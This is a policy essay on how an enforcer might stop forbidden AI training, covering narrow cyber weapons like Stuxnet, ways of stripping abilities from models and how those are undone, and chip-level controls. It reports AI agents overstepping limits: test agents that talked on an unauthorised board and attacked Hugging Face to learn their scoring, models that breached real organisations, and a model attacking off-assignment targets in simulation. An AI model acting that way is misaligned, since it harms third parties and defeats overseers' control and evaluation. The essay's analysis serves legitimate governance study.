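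Stuxnet spread far more widely than the damage it caused. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran, and had seen infections in more than 155 countries. The count excluded computers that could not reach the internet. Stuxnet's makers had made some effort to contain it, since the copy on each infected USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers.

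Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) considered Stuxnet a reasonable but not certain explanation. Up to 10% of these centrifuges broke each year already, and nobody outside Iran had confirmed that the plant used the two makes of converter that Stuxnet targeted. But Stuxnet's code contained both 1,064 hertz, the centrifuge's standard speed, and 1,410 hertz, about the speed at which its aluminium rotor flies apart. By October 2011 their employer, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), stated without qualification that Stuxnet had led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges. That was between 11% and 12% of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Iran continued to stockpile enriched uranium, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled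 Iran but atom work goes on* (2011).

Stuxnet's narrow targeting may have limited the damage. Another group of nearly 3,000 centrifuges at the plant showed no obvious harm, and Albright and colleagues suggest this group may have had too few of the targeted converters to trigger Stuxnet. Iran had also bought converters from German and Turkish companies, so a change of supplier could have protected some machines by accident.

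A payload aimed at hidden training runs could make similar checks, such as looking for thousands of linked AI chips that have run at nearly full load for weeks. But a lawful cluster might pass these checks too, and the owner of a hidden run could disguise the equipment or vary the load once they guessed what the enforcer was checking for. Looser checks would catch more disguised clusters but also more lawful ones.

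### What makes a cyber weapon discriminating

In 2017 the computer scientists Steven Bellovin and Susan Landau and the cyber policy scholar Herbert Lin proposed two conditions that a cyber weapon must meet for its owner to use it discriminately. The owner must be able to direct it against explicitly chosen targets, and the weapon must then minimise significant harm to everything else.

The first condition requires the weapon to recognise its target, for instance from a network address, the type of controller or, ideally, the serial numbers of parts. The weapon must also spread without causing serious disruption. Bellovin, Landau and Lin think Stuxnet would easily pass this test and that the Morris worm, which disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, would fail it. They also considered machine-readable labels for protected systems such as hospitals, but an army or the owner of a hidden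 training run could put the same label on its own computers.

The second condition is harder to meet because the attacker has to know which other systems depend on the target. A foreign ministry's mail server may also carry the health ministry's mail. Damaging a machine can do more harm to connected systems than destroying it, since they may keep working when they lose the connection but fail to detect that the data they receive is wrong. An enforcer that secretly corrupted a training run would create this kind of risk if somebody later used the finished model to run a factory.

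To meet either condition, an attacker has to spy on the target first. A cyberattack usually needs more intelligence than a physical attack, according to the National Academies' *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics of U.S. Cyberattack Capabilities*. Symantec thought that Stuxnet's makers needed the plant's design documents and a working copy of its equipment, and that five to ten core developers may have spent six months on the program. An enforcer that wanted very precise payloads would therefore need deeper access to other countries' networks, which it could also use for a much less precise attack.

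Thomas Rid, who doubts that cyber war will take place, argues in The Register's *The cyber-weapons paradox* (2012) that the deeper a program can get into one system, the less likely it is to damage any other. Stuxnet fits this argument, since its sabotage code would have been useless against a power station with different controllers, but NotPetya did enormous damage by erasing ordinary Windows computers. Rid's argument is therefore much more reassuring about weapons that sabotage machinery than about an enforcer that stops training runs by erasing servers.

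The two conditions are also too weak to support the critics of the supremacy argument, because they only describe a weapon that its owner can aim. A guided bomb meets them, but its owner can still aim it at a hospital. A weapon limits its owner only if it would be useless against other targets even after the owner changed the settings. Stuxnet came fairly close, because its makers would have had to write new sabotage code for a different kind of plant, though they could have reused almost everything else.

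### Narrowing the access

The part of Stuxnet that got it into computers was much more general than its payload. It used four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed and that would have worked on office computers in any country. With a different payload, the same program could have erased the files on the computers it infected.

It is hard to develop a means of access that works only against AI projects, because organisations of every kind use much of the same technology. An enforcer could restrict itself to flaws in software that only large AI clusters use, such as the programs that divide a training run among thousands of chips. Those flaws would be of little use against a water company. But the enforcer would first have to reach the cluster, usually through office computers, suppliers or staff, and the methods for doing that could also work against other organisations. Tampering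 with AI chips before they are sold would avoid some of this problem.

Others can also copy a narrow weapon's methods. Albright and colleagues worried that a hostile country might turn a modified Stuxnet against American power grids. According to an article in War on the Rocks, fears about the side effects of cyberattacks may be exaggerated, and any such effects may be temporary. Bellovin, Landau and Lin suggest that attackers reveal the flaws they exploited after an operation so that potential victims can fix them. An enforcer could do this after destroying one cluster, but it would then need a new way into the next.

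Aitel (2016), in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, objected that a draft of the Bellovin paper made its task harder by putting spying tools and attack tools in one category. The distinction matters for an enforcer's promises, because an enforcer could truthfully say that it had only one destructive payload, for AI clusters, while keeping spying tools inside every ministry in a country.

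### Nitro Zeus

The United States prepared a much broader attack on Iran alongside its narrow ones. *U.S. Had Cyberattack Plan if Iran Nuclear Dispute Led to Conflict* (2016), a New York Times article reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, describes the plan, code-named Nitro Zeus. It would have disabled Iran's air defences, communications and crucial parts of its power grid if diplomacy failed and war followed. At its height, the planning involved thousands of American military and intelligence staff and tens of millions of dollars. Staff placed implants in Iranian networks that could monitor activity there and, on the president's order, attack the country's infrastructure.

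American intelligence agencies meanwhile planned a separate operation to put a destructive program into the buried enrichment plant at Fordow. It was to follow Olympic Games, which the article gives as the code name for the American and Israeli cyberattack on Natanz. The government shelved Nitro Zeus after the 2015 nuclear agreement and never carried out the Fordow operation.

One government thus built a very narrow weapon against a forbidden project and also prepared to disable much of the country running that project. States being policed would have good reason to remember this if an enforcer showed them a narrow weapon and asked for their trust.

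The same history also counts against a simple form of the supremacy argument, because the ability to sabotage centrifuges did not automatically give the United States the ability to shut down Iran. It still needed thousands of people to prepare the second attack. It is also unclear whether Nitro Zeus would have worked. Its planners had only sketchy knowledge of how Iranian networks connected, and they warned of significant effects on civilians if they had to cut large parts of the grid. The account also relies on participants, some of them anonymous, and the White House and Pentagon declined to comment.

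Around 2010, the gap between a narrow ability and a general one was wide largely because closing it took so much skilled labour. A very capable AI would replace much of that labour.

### Removing abilities from an AI model

If the broader attack is easy because the model is general, engineers could try to give the enforcer a less general one. The table lists the main methods. Weights are the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned.

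| Method | What the developer does | How an enforcer with the weights could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline certain requests | Train it a little more, to comply |
| Restricted access | Puts filters around the model or limits who can use it | Turn the filters off |
| Unlearning | Alters a finished model to suppress some of its knowledge | Retrain it on the missing subject or use an earlier copy |
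| Data filtering | Takes a subject out of the training text beforehand | Give the model documents on the subject or train another model |
| Specialist model | Trains a model for one kind of task | Train another specialist |

Refusal training can reduce casual misuse, but developers have to avoid blocking legitimate security work. The test set *CyberDualEval* (2026) therefore counts two kinds of error: helping with risky requests and refusing legitimate defensive ones. Neither count shows whether the model still has the underlying ability, which it usually does. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes from earlier research that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it.

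Unlearning tries to remove a harmful ability from a model, but often damages other abilities too. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that harmful and harmless tasks use some of the same vocabulary and reasoning, so a change meant to suppress the harmful tasks also affects the harmless ones through shared weights. It proposes mapping the internal activity that harmless questions produce and protecting that region.

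Most researchers want to keep a model's defensive skills and remove its offensive ones. An enforcer would have a harder version of this problem, because it needs a model that can break into a guarded datacentre but not a bank. Those two tasks have even more in common than attack and defence do.

Filtering the training data has given better results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several fairly small models from scratch, some on text without material related to biological weapons. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models knew little about the subject and did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

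The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with earlier safeguards, which can generally be undone within a few hundred training steps. This is an advance for developers who publish a model's weights and worry about how others will use them.

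Filtering the training data is much less of an obstacle to an enforcer. The longest retraining attack used only about 0.05% of the original 550 billion training tokens, and an enforcer could retrain a model for much longer. The filtered models could also use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Another technique, which scrambles a model's processing of forbidden subjects, gave some protection against this. But no defense that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who combined retraining with supplied documents.

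Their tests were also about biology, where much of the danger lies in particular facts. Cybersecurity is harder to filter. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tests a related method, which puts a special marker before hazardous sentences in the training text. General text was enough to preserve the model's other knowledge in the biology tests, but the researchers added 4,173 cybersecurity documents for the cybersecurity tests. Ordinary security knowledge is so similar to the hazardous kind that the model would otherwise tend to refuse harmless questions.

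An enforcer's developer could still leave manuals for power stations, payment systems and weapons out of the model's training data, so that it would know less about how to damage them. But in OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra could already work out what most unfamiliar programs did from their finished versions alone. A model with that skill could make up for much of the missing training by studying a stolen copy of a controller's software.

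If AISI is right that cyber skill grows out of general programming ability, a model trained only to attack AI clusters could also attack other targets. To defeat a serious defender, it would have to know a lot about Linux, networks and passwords, all of which banks use too. A fixed program would be narrower. The enforcer could have its general model write one program, have people check it, and then use only that program. It could not choose a new target, but it also could not adapt if the owner had changed the equipment.

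### Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company describing them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks some high-risk work in cybersecurity and scientific research. Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offers it only to approved organisations, as TechSpot reports.

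The previous versions, released in June, worked in much the same way. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, Fable 5 had classifiers, programs that watch for prompts about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When they detected one, a weaker model called Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* puts this at under 5% of sessions on average and says the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, by Anthropic's own figures, the cyber safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by about five points on tasks unrelated to hacking.

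These safeguards limit what Fable's users may do but leave the weights unchanged, so Anthropic did not have to teach Mythos anything that Fable lacked. An enforcer running its own model would control the safeguards, as Anthropic does. If it used a Fable-like version for ordinary work and promised to attack only AI projects, it could break the promise by changing some settings.

Restricted access would be more useful if the enforcer did not hold the weights. A separate body could run the model, review each request and refuse to help attack a power grid. The enforcer then could not use the model against other kinds of targets on its own, though the separate body could.

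### Models that strayed outside their assignments

Even if an enforcer intends to attack only AI projects, its models might attack other targets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. These agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test was scoring them.

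At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests since April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). This happened partly because Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly. Secret operations against foreign networks are unlikely to involve fewer errors, because the enforcer knows those networks much less well than a company knows its own tests.

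AISI has measured how often AI models attack targets outside their assignment, using a simulation that put no real systems at risk. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports the results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. A supply-chain attack reaches victims through something they get from a supplier. Astra completed one on targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Two models in one simulation do not establish a trend, but in this test the more capable model strayed from its assignment more often.

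An enforcer might try to reach a hidden training run through its suppliers, because the owner would probably have cut the run's direct connections. A model told to stop the run might tamper with a cooling company's software, which hospitals might also use. If an enforcer carried out ten operations, each as likely to stray as Astra's runs in the simulation, the chance of at least one stray attack would be about 97%. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, it would be about 48%. Real rates could be much lower or higher, depending on the task and the enforcer's controls.

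An enforcer could require human approval before the model enters each new system and allow only people to release a payload. This would slow an operation down, but an enforcer usually has months to stop a training run. These controls would be harder to maintain in a war or against a run that was about to finish. A model in a test is usually contained by blocking its outside connections, but an enforcer cannot do that when the model has to reach an outside target.

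Stray attacks would make the enforcer's promises harder to believe, because a government whose hospitals had lost their cooling could not reliably tell an accident from a warning. They would not give the enforcer any extra power it could use deliberately. They also show that instructing a model to attack only one kind of target does little to limit what it can attack.

### Checking a weapon without revealing it

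Other states would want evidence that the enforcer's weapon could attack only one kind of target, but the enforcer could not safely let them read the code. They could compromise on a test in which inspectors bring equipment from banks, hospitals and power stations, and the enforcer uses the weapon on it out of their sight. The inspectors would see only whether their equipment still worked.

If inspectors tested the weapon on 300 randomly chosen systems and it damaged none, they could be about 95% confident that it would damage fewer than 1% of similar systems. But a weapon's maker chooses targets deliberately. Stuxnet would have passed this test on almost any equipment, and a weapon with a second trigger for one country's radar stations would pass too, unless the sample included that type of radar.

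One of the better ways to limit a weapon to a single target is to encrypt the important part of its code with a key derived from the target machine. Bellovin, Landau and Lin describe this method, which the makers of a spying program called Gauss used. The code stays encrypted on any other machine, so anyone who finds it will have a hard time reusing it. But this also makes the weapon even harder to inspect, because inspectors cannot read the code without either the target machine or the enforcer's help.

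Inspection is much easier after an attack. Symantec's researchers worked out Stuxnet's checks from copies that had spread beyond the plant, and confirmed that its payload was very specific. They also found a second sabotage routine, for a different Siemens controller, that its makers had left unfinished. An enforcer could make such inspections more reliable by giving inspectors a digital fingerprint of each weapon before using it. Inspectors could not reconstruct the code from the fingerprint, but if someone recovered a copy after the attack, they could confirm that it was the program the enforcer had declared. This would discourage the enforcer from quietly using a broader weapon. Inspectors would still learn nothing about weapons the enforcer had not used.

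Inspectors could instead examine the model by asking it to attack simulated banks and power grids. A failure would be weak evidence that it lacked the ability, because the developer could have trained it to fail. iTnews reports that Fable 5 already had a hidden safeguard that made it less useful, without notice, to anyone it detected building a rival frontier model. Its developer also found the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Inspectors would do better to retrain a copy themselves and see how quickly the missing skill came back, as O'Brien's team did. They would need the weights, which the enforcer would be very reluctant to hand over.

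### When the maker keeps the general model

Even a perfect inspection would cover only the weapon or model that the enforcer had submitted. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that would make it easy for a developer to hold two versions of a model. The method steers unwanted knowledge into a chosen part of the weights, which the developer can delete after training. A single training run thus produces a full model and a reduced one, and the researchers note that a developer could keep both and deploy each where appropriate. They tested the method on harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge of Spanish, with models too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. If it works on larger models, an enforcer could show inspectors a reduced model that really was narrow and keep the full one elsewhere.

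An enforcer that builds a narrow weapon has taken some trouble to avoid harming bystanders. That is evidence about its intentions, and other states may reasonably trust it a little more. But while the full model exists, the weapon is hardly any evidence about what the enforcer could do next month, because the same model could write another weapon for other targets.

States could divide the work so that no single body had both the general model and the authority to use the weapons it produced. The sanctioned project would keep the model and produce fixed payloads, while a separate agency with no model of its own would decide when to use them. The agency would be far from supreme, and it could stop only the kinds of project for which it had payloads. The project would still have the general ability, so the danger would shift to the project unless it had no access to foreign networks and someone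 could verify this. The two bodies could also cooperate, or one government could take over both.

Deleting the general model would be a firmer limit. A plan with a sanctioned project rules this out, because the project exists to build such models. Under a worldwide halt, governments could agree to delete every model above a certain level of cyber ability and have people write their weapons, as was done for Stuxnet. They would have to find every copy, including those that companies and other governments made before the halt.

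## Controls built into AI chips

Controls built into AI chips could block forbidden training without an enforcer having to break into the datacentre. Researchers have proposed several such controls, and by December 2026 the US Congress was close to requiring a mild version of one. None of them would directly affect missiles or power grids, so they are one of the more promising ways to give an enforcer the ability to stop AI projects and do little else. But some would let a foreign government switch off every AI chip in a country, which could be very damaging if much of its economy ran on AI.

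### Five controls

| Control | What triggers it | What stops | What keeps working | How an owner might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A chip fails to prove where it is | Nothing, unless the designer adds a lock | The chip | Copy the chip's secret key to a machine in the permitted place |
| Expiring licence | The licence runs out | The whole chip, or most of its speed | Chips with valid licences | Steal the signing key, or bypass the check on each chip |
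| Cluster limit | The owner links too many chips | Fast connections beyond the limit | Every chip, in smaller groups | Join the groups over ordinary networks |
| Remote off-switch | The enforcer sends a signal | The whole chip | Chips the signal cannot reach | Disconnect or shield the chips |
| Keys held by several parties | Too few key holders sign | Whatever the keys control | Anything already licensed | Hack, bribe or threaten enough key holders |

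Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual location check. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key that proves its identity, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. The owner can only make the chip seem farther away, by delaying its reply. Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100s, though *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is unclear whether current chips could withstand physical attempts to extract the key. The check can expose smuggling, but it cannot detect a state training a forbidden model on chips it is allowed to own.

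A simple off-switch would not work well against a hidden training run, because the owner could keep the signal from reaching the chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. A block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, usually through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature before adding to its allowance of operations. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing a small but essential job, such as addition or routing data.

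Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. To unlock a chip, the owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits. The owner would then have to repeat this on thousands of other chips. By contrast, an attacker in computer security usually needs only one way in. Petrie designed the system mainly to resist a secret private project with about $1 billion. A state would be a harder opponent, since it might have helped to make the chips or know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography.

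*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks 20 mechanisms by feasibility and places hardware off-switches and meters that count a chip's computation among those that still need research. Software-based location checks are much closer to use. A weaker form of licence could also come sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that a firmware update could add such licences to some existing chips within a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says they would very probably fail against a state unless inspectors also installed something like security cameras to catch tampering.

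Cluster limits leave every chip running but restrict how many can work together. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a design from RAND called "fixed set", which restricts chips' network connections so that nobody can combine them into a large cluster. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that owners should need explicit permission to enlarge a network of chips. Such limits hinder frontier training more than the use of finished models, because training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, whereas a finished model can usually answer questions on far fewer. Training methods that exchange data less often weaken these limits because they can use slower connections.

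In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) write that a more elaborate control could probably detect and block such methods. They propose a separate processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case, to check the chip's work against agreed rules. Writing those rules would be hard, because the same computation can be harmless or dangerous depending on how someone uses the result.

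### Five governments with keys

Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue a licence, so that a thief who stole one key could not unlock every chip. If *n* governments hold keys and a licence needs *k* signatures, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block the licence, and so switch chips off, by refusing to sign. The table assumes five governments.

| Signatures needed | Governments that must agree to license a forbidden run | Governments that can switch off a country's chips by refusing |
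|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures makes cheating hardest, but it also lets any one government shut off everyone else's chips by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, no government can easily shut off another's chips, but any key holder can license its own forbidden run. Requiring three is a compromise, though three allies could still shut off the chips of the other two, or of a country with no key.

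Aarne and Petrie see some value in letting rivals switch off one another's chips. Each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing, so the one falling behind could press the leader to slow down or share its technology. They compare this to a less explosive form of MAIM. A drawback is that small countries would depend on both blocs.

The keys would also be a tempting target, because destroying every copy would permanently stop all the chips once their licences ran out. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several countries, using different keys for different batches of chips, and issuing licences that last for days so that a broken connection does not cause an immediate shutdown.

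### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to include it in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

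The Act is much weaker than the controls researchers have proposed. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a reliable way to tell whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden country. Electronic location checks would qualify, but so would regular audits or a trusted American company's statement that it still has all its chips. The requirement would not apply to chips inside the United States.

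Supporters and critics disagree about whether the Act could lead to kill switches in chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly forbids them. Huizenga's text says only that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require them. It also tells the Secretary to study further ways to prevent unauthorised use of chips, and lets the Secretary require any that seem appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that the bill would have officials assess mechanisms that check a chip's workload, slow the chip down or switch it off. A court might well decide that the kill-switch clause limits what the Secretary can require, but a later Congress could repeal the clause.

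Nvidia, which designs most of the chips at issue, objects to any built-in off-switch. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that an off-switch would create a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since foreign customers may not buy chips that Washington can disable. Its security argument is strong against a secret switch with one key. The argument is weaker against a published design that needs several parties to approve a shutdown, though even that design would add a way to disable many chips at once.

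Nvidia has been more willing to accept tracking. It introduced its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software as an optional service in 2025. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia will require the software at foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the world's total. Since customers install it themselves, a state could remove it from the chips in a hidden cluster, though the customer might then have trouble buying more.

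The Chinese government already suspects that American chips contain hidden controls. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia in 2025 to explain whether its H20 chips had a backdoor. Nvidia denied that they did. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the defence bill.

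### Economic coercion through computing power

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that states can exploit global networks whose central points they control. These states can monitor what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. The United States used SWIFT records to trace terrorist funding after the September 11 attacks, and Iranian banks lost access to the system in 2012 under American and European pressure.

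Chip controls could give a state the same two kinds of power. Location checks would show it where other countries keep their AI chips, and expiring licences would let it disable those chips.

The United States already restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips without building controls into them. Some Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips have rented them in other countries. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* describes a rule that the Commerce Department introduced in November 2026 to prevent this. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, and to supply datacentres they know will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule exempts some systems that recommend products or social media posts, so the department made some attempt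 to spare ordinary commerce.

Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports the Chinese foreign ministry's response to the rule. In Schelling's terms, the rule is closer to brute force than to coercion, because its stated purpose is to deny access and it demands no concession. But the department decides who gets a licence, so a later administration could demand a concession in return for one. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, which could make such a bargain harmful to the United States.

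An off-switch built into AI chips would be a better tool for coercion than a cyberattack. The enforcer could prove that the switch worked by withholding licences for an hour, and the victim could not respond by repairing a flaw, because the switch would be part of the chips' design. The enforcer could also restore service as soon as the victim complied, which would help make its promises believable. So although the switch would affect fewer kinds of equipment than a cyber weapon, threats to use it might succeed more often.

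The harm such a control could do to a country would depend on how much the country relied on AI, and that reliance may well grow. Nvidia says that its chips are in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems. Huizenga's text covers only chips designed or marketed for datacentres. That should exclude most such equipment, but not a hospital's AI service that runs in a datacentre or an army's intelligence analysis that runs on licensed chips. If those chips were disabled, the army could still fire its missiles, but its commanders might have to choose targets without the AI help they were used to.

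States could protect themselves against a shutdown by keeping spare unlicensed chips, older software and staff who can work without AI, or by buying chips from another supplier. Russia built its own bank messaging system after Western politicians talked in 2014 of cutting it off from SWIFT. An enforcer that used its off-switch in a trade dispute would similarly give every country a reason to build its own chips.

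### One million chips

Suppose a state has 1 million AI chips. It uses 100,000 of them for a forbidden training job that would take 100 days, and the other 900,000 for services such as translation, fraud checks and medical imaging.

| Control | Chips that stop | Forbidden job | Ordinary services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch for the whole fleet | 1,000,000 | Stops | All stop |
| Refusing licences to the offending chips | 100,000 | Stops, if the enforcer knows which chips to choose | Keep running |
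| Limit of 1,000 linked chips | None | Would take about 27 years | Keep running |

The fleet-wide switch stops ten times as many chips as enforcement requires, and the ability to stop the extra 900,000 would make it useful for coercion. Refusing licences only to the offending chips is more precise, but an enforcer that can license each chip separately can also refuse all of them. The first two rows therefore differ only in how many chips the enforcer chooses to stop.

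The cluster limit removes most of that choice. It applies before the job starts, so the enforcer does not have to find the job or decide to act. It also gives the enforcer very little to threaten, because ordinary services need no permission. A few lawful users, such as weather forecasters, might need more than 1,000 linked chips and would have to ask for an exemption, but power over them would be much less serious than power over the whole economy.

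The 27-year figure holds only if the owner can use just one group of 1,000 chips. If the owner could connect all 100 groups over ordinary networks at a tenth of the usual efficiency, the job would take less than three years. The limit therefore has to block slow connections between groups as well as fast ones within them, which is harder to do without disturbing ordinary traffic.

Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, a job that would take 1,000 chips 27 years today would take them 100 days a little over four years from now. To keep the job at 27 years, regulators would by then have to cut the limit to about 10 chips, which might be too few to run the largest models for ordinary customers. Aarne and Petrie answer that regulators need to govern only the moving frontier, because whoever has the most computing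 power will stay ahead and can use that lead to defend against weaker models. That may be true where a sanctioned project keeps advancing. Under a worldwide halt no project would be advancing, so the limit would have to tighten unless the halt also slowed research on algorithms.

### Widening a limit by later update

A state that accepts a limit on cluster size would want to know that the enforcer could not later turn it into a way to disable the chips. The strongest protection is to build the limit into the chip's permanent circuits and give the chip no way to accept new rules, so that no later order could expand the restriction. But then nobody could tighten the limit as algorithms improved, or fix it if an owner found a way around it.

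A limit in firmware is easier to adjust and to abuse. Chips with the right security features accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and a government could order the manufacturer to sign a version with an off-switch. The owner could refuse to install it, but if the chips also needed regular licences, the enforcer could withhold renewal until the owner installed it. A state that wants a cluster limit to stay narrow should therefore avoid combining it with expiring licences, even if the two seem to serve separate purposes.

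Aarne and Petrie propose a compromise in which chips accept new rules only if all or most of the participating states have signed them. If every signature is necessary, each state can veto wider controls. With licences, by contrast, requiring every signature lets one state shut down everyone's chips. But the veto can also block repairs. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state might find a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, then refuse to sign the update that would fix it, leaving every other state bound by the rules.

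States would also have to trust that the chips contained no hidden switch. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs each build a control processor, and that the device lock itself if the two processors' outputs differ. Neither bloc could secretly loosen the rules alone, but either might be able to lock the other's chips by deliberately changing its own processor's output. Smaller states could trust the design only if they believed the blocs would not work together against them.

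An enforcer could still demand broader controls in the next generation of chips. But owners would have to buy and install those chips, which would take years and give them time to object, stockpile or find another supplier. Engineers can probably make widening a narrow limit slow and conspicuous, but not impossible. That is still better protection than a promise in a mandate, which a government could break overnight.

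### Chips that escape the controls

Controls built into new chips don't affect the more than 20 million frontier AI chips that companies have already made without them. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these chips and a recall of some to add controls. They expect the census to find most of the chips, but accept that no census could prove that a government has no secret datacentre. Even a small leak of chips could supply such a datacentre. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. At about $31,000 each, that would buy 32,000 H100s, more than enough for a hidden cluster of 20,000.

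Controlled chips could also be sabotaged during manufacturing or altered by their owners after delivery. To catch sabotage during manufacturing, Aarne and Petrie suggest testing and imaging one in every thousand finished devices. If the tests never missed a compromised device, they would have a 63% chance of detecting sabotage that affected 1,000 devices. They would almost certainly detect sabotage of 10,000 devices, but would usually miss sabotage of 100. To detect changes made by owners after delivery, inspectors would need to visit, install cameras and check records of when each chip had been switched off.

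A state with its own chip industry could make chips without any controls, though Aarne and Petrie think this would happen gradually enough for others to react. The United States could try to slow this in China through the Match Act, which was added to the defence bill alongside the Chip Security Act. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Match Act would make American allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. But this would also give China more reason to build its own.

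Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to guard against all three problems by watching AI researchers and penetrating other countries' militaries and intelligence services. Chip controls would therefore reduce the need for such intrusive searches without removing it.

How much force the enforcer needs depends largely on how many uncontrolled chips remain and who has them. If controls covered 99.9% of 20 million chips, the remaining 20,000 could form one cluster, but only if a single owner collected them all. Customs officers, informers and local police might be enough to prevent that. At 95% coverage, the remaining one million chips could form fifty clusters of that size. If a capable state hid some of them underground, the enforcer would again need insiders, cyberattacks or bombers.

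Waiting for the uncontrolled chips to wear out would not necessarily help. If a fifth of them wore out each year and nobody replaced them, 1 million would fall to about 330,000 in five years. But if algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the remaining chips could together train more capable models every year.

The largest supply of uncontrolled chips would probably be in a state that had rejected the ban and could make its own chips, most likely China. If China agreed to build controls into its chips, the enforcer might have little to do beyond finding smuggled chips and older chips made without controls. If China refused, controls on everyone else's chips would hardly change how strong the enforcer had to be, because it would still have to stop training runs inside a nuclear-armed state.
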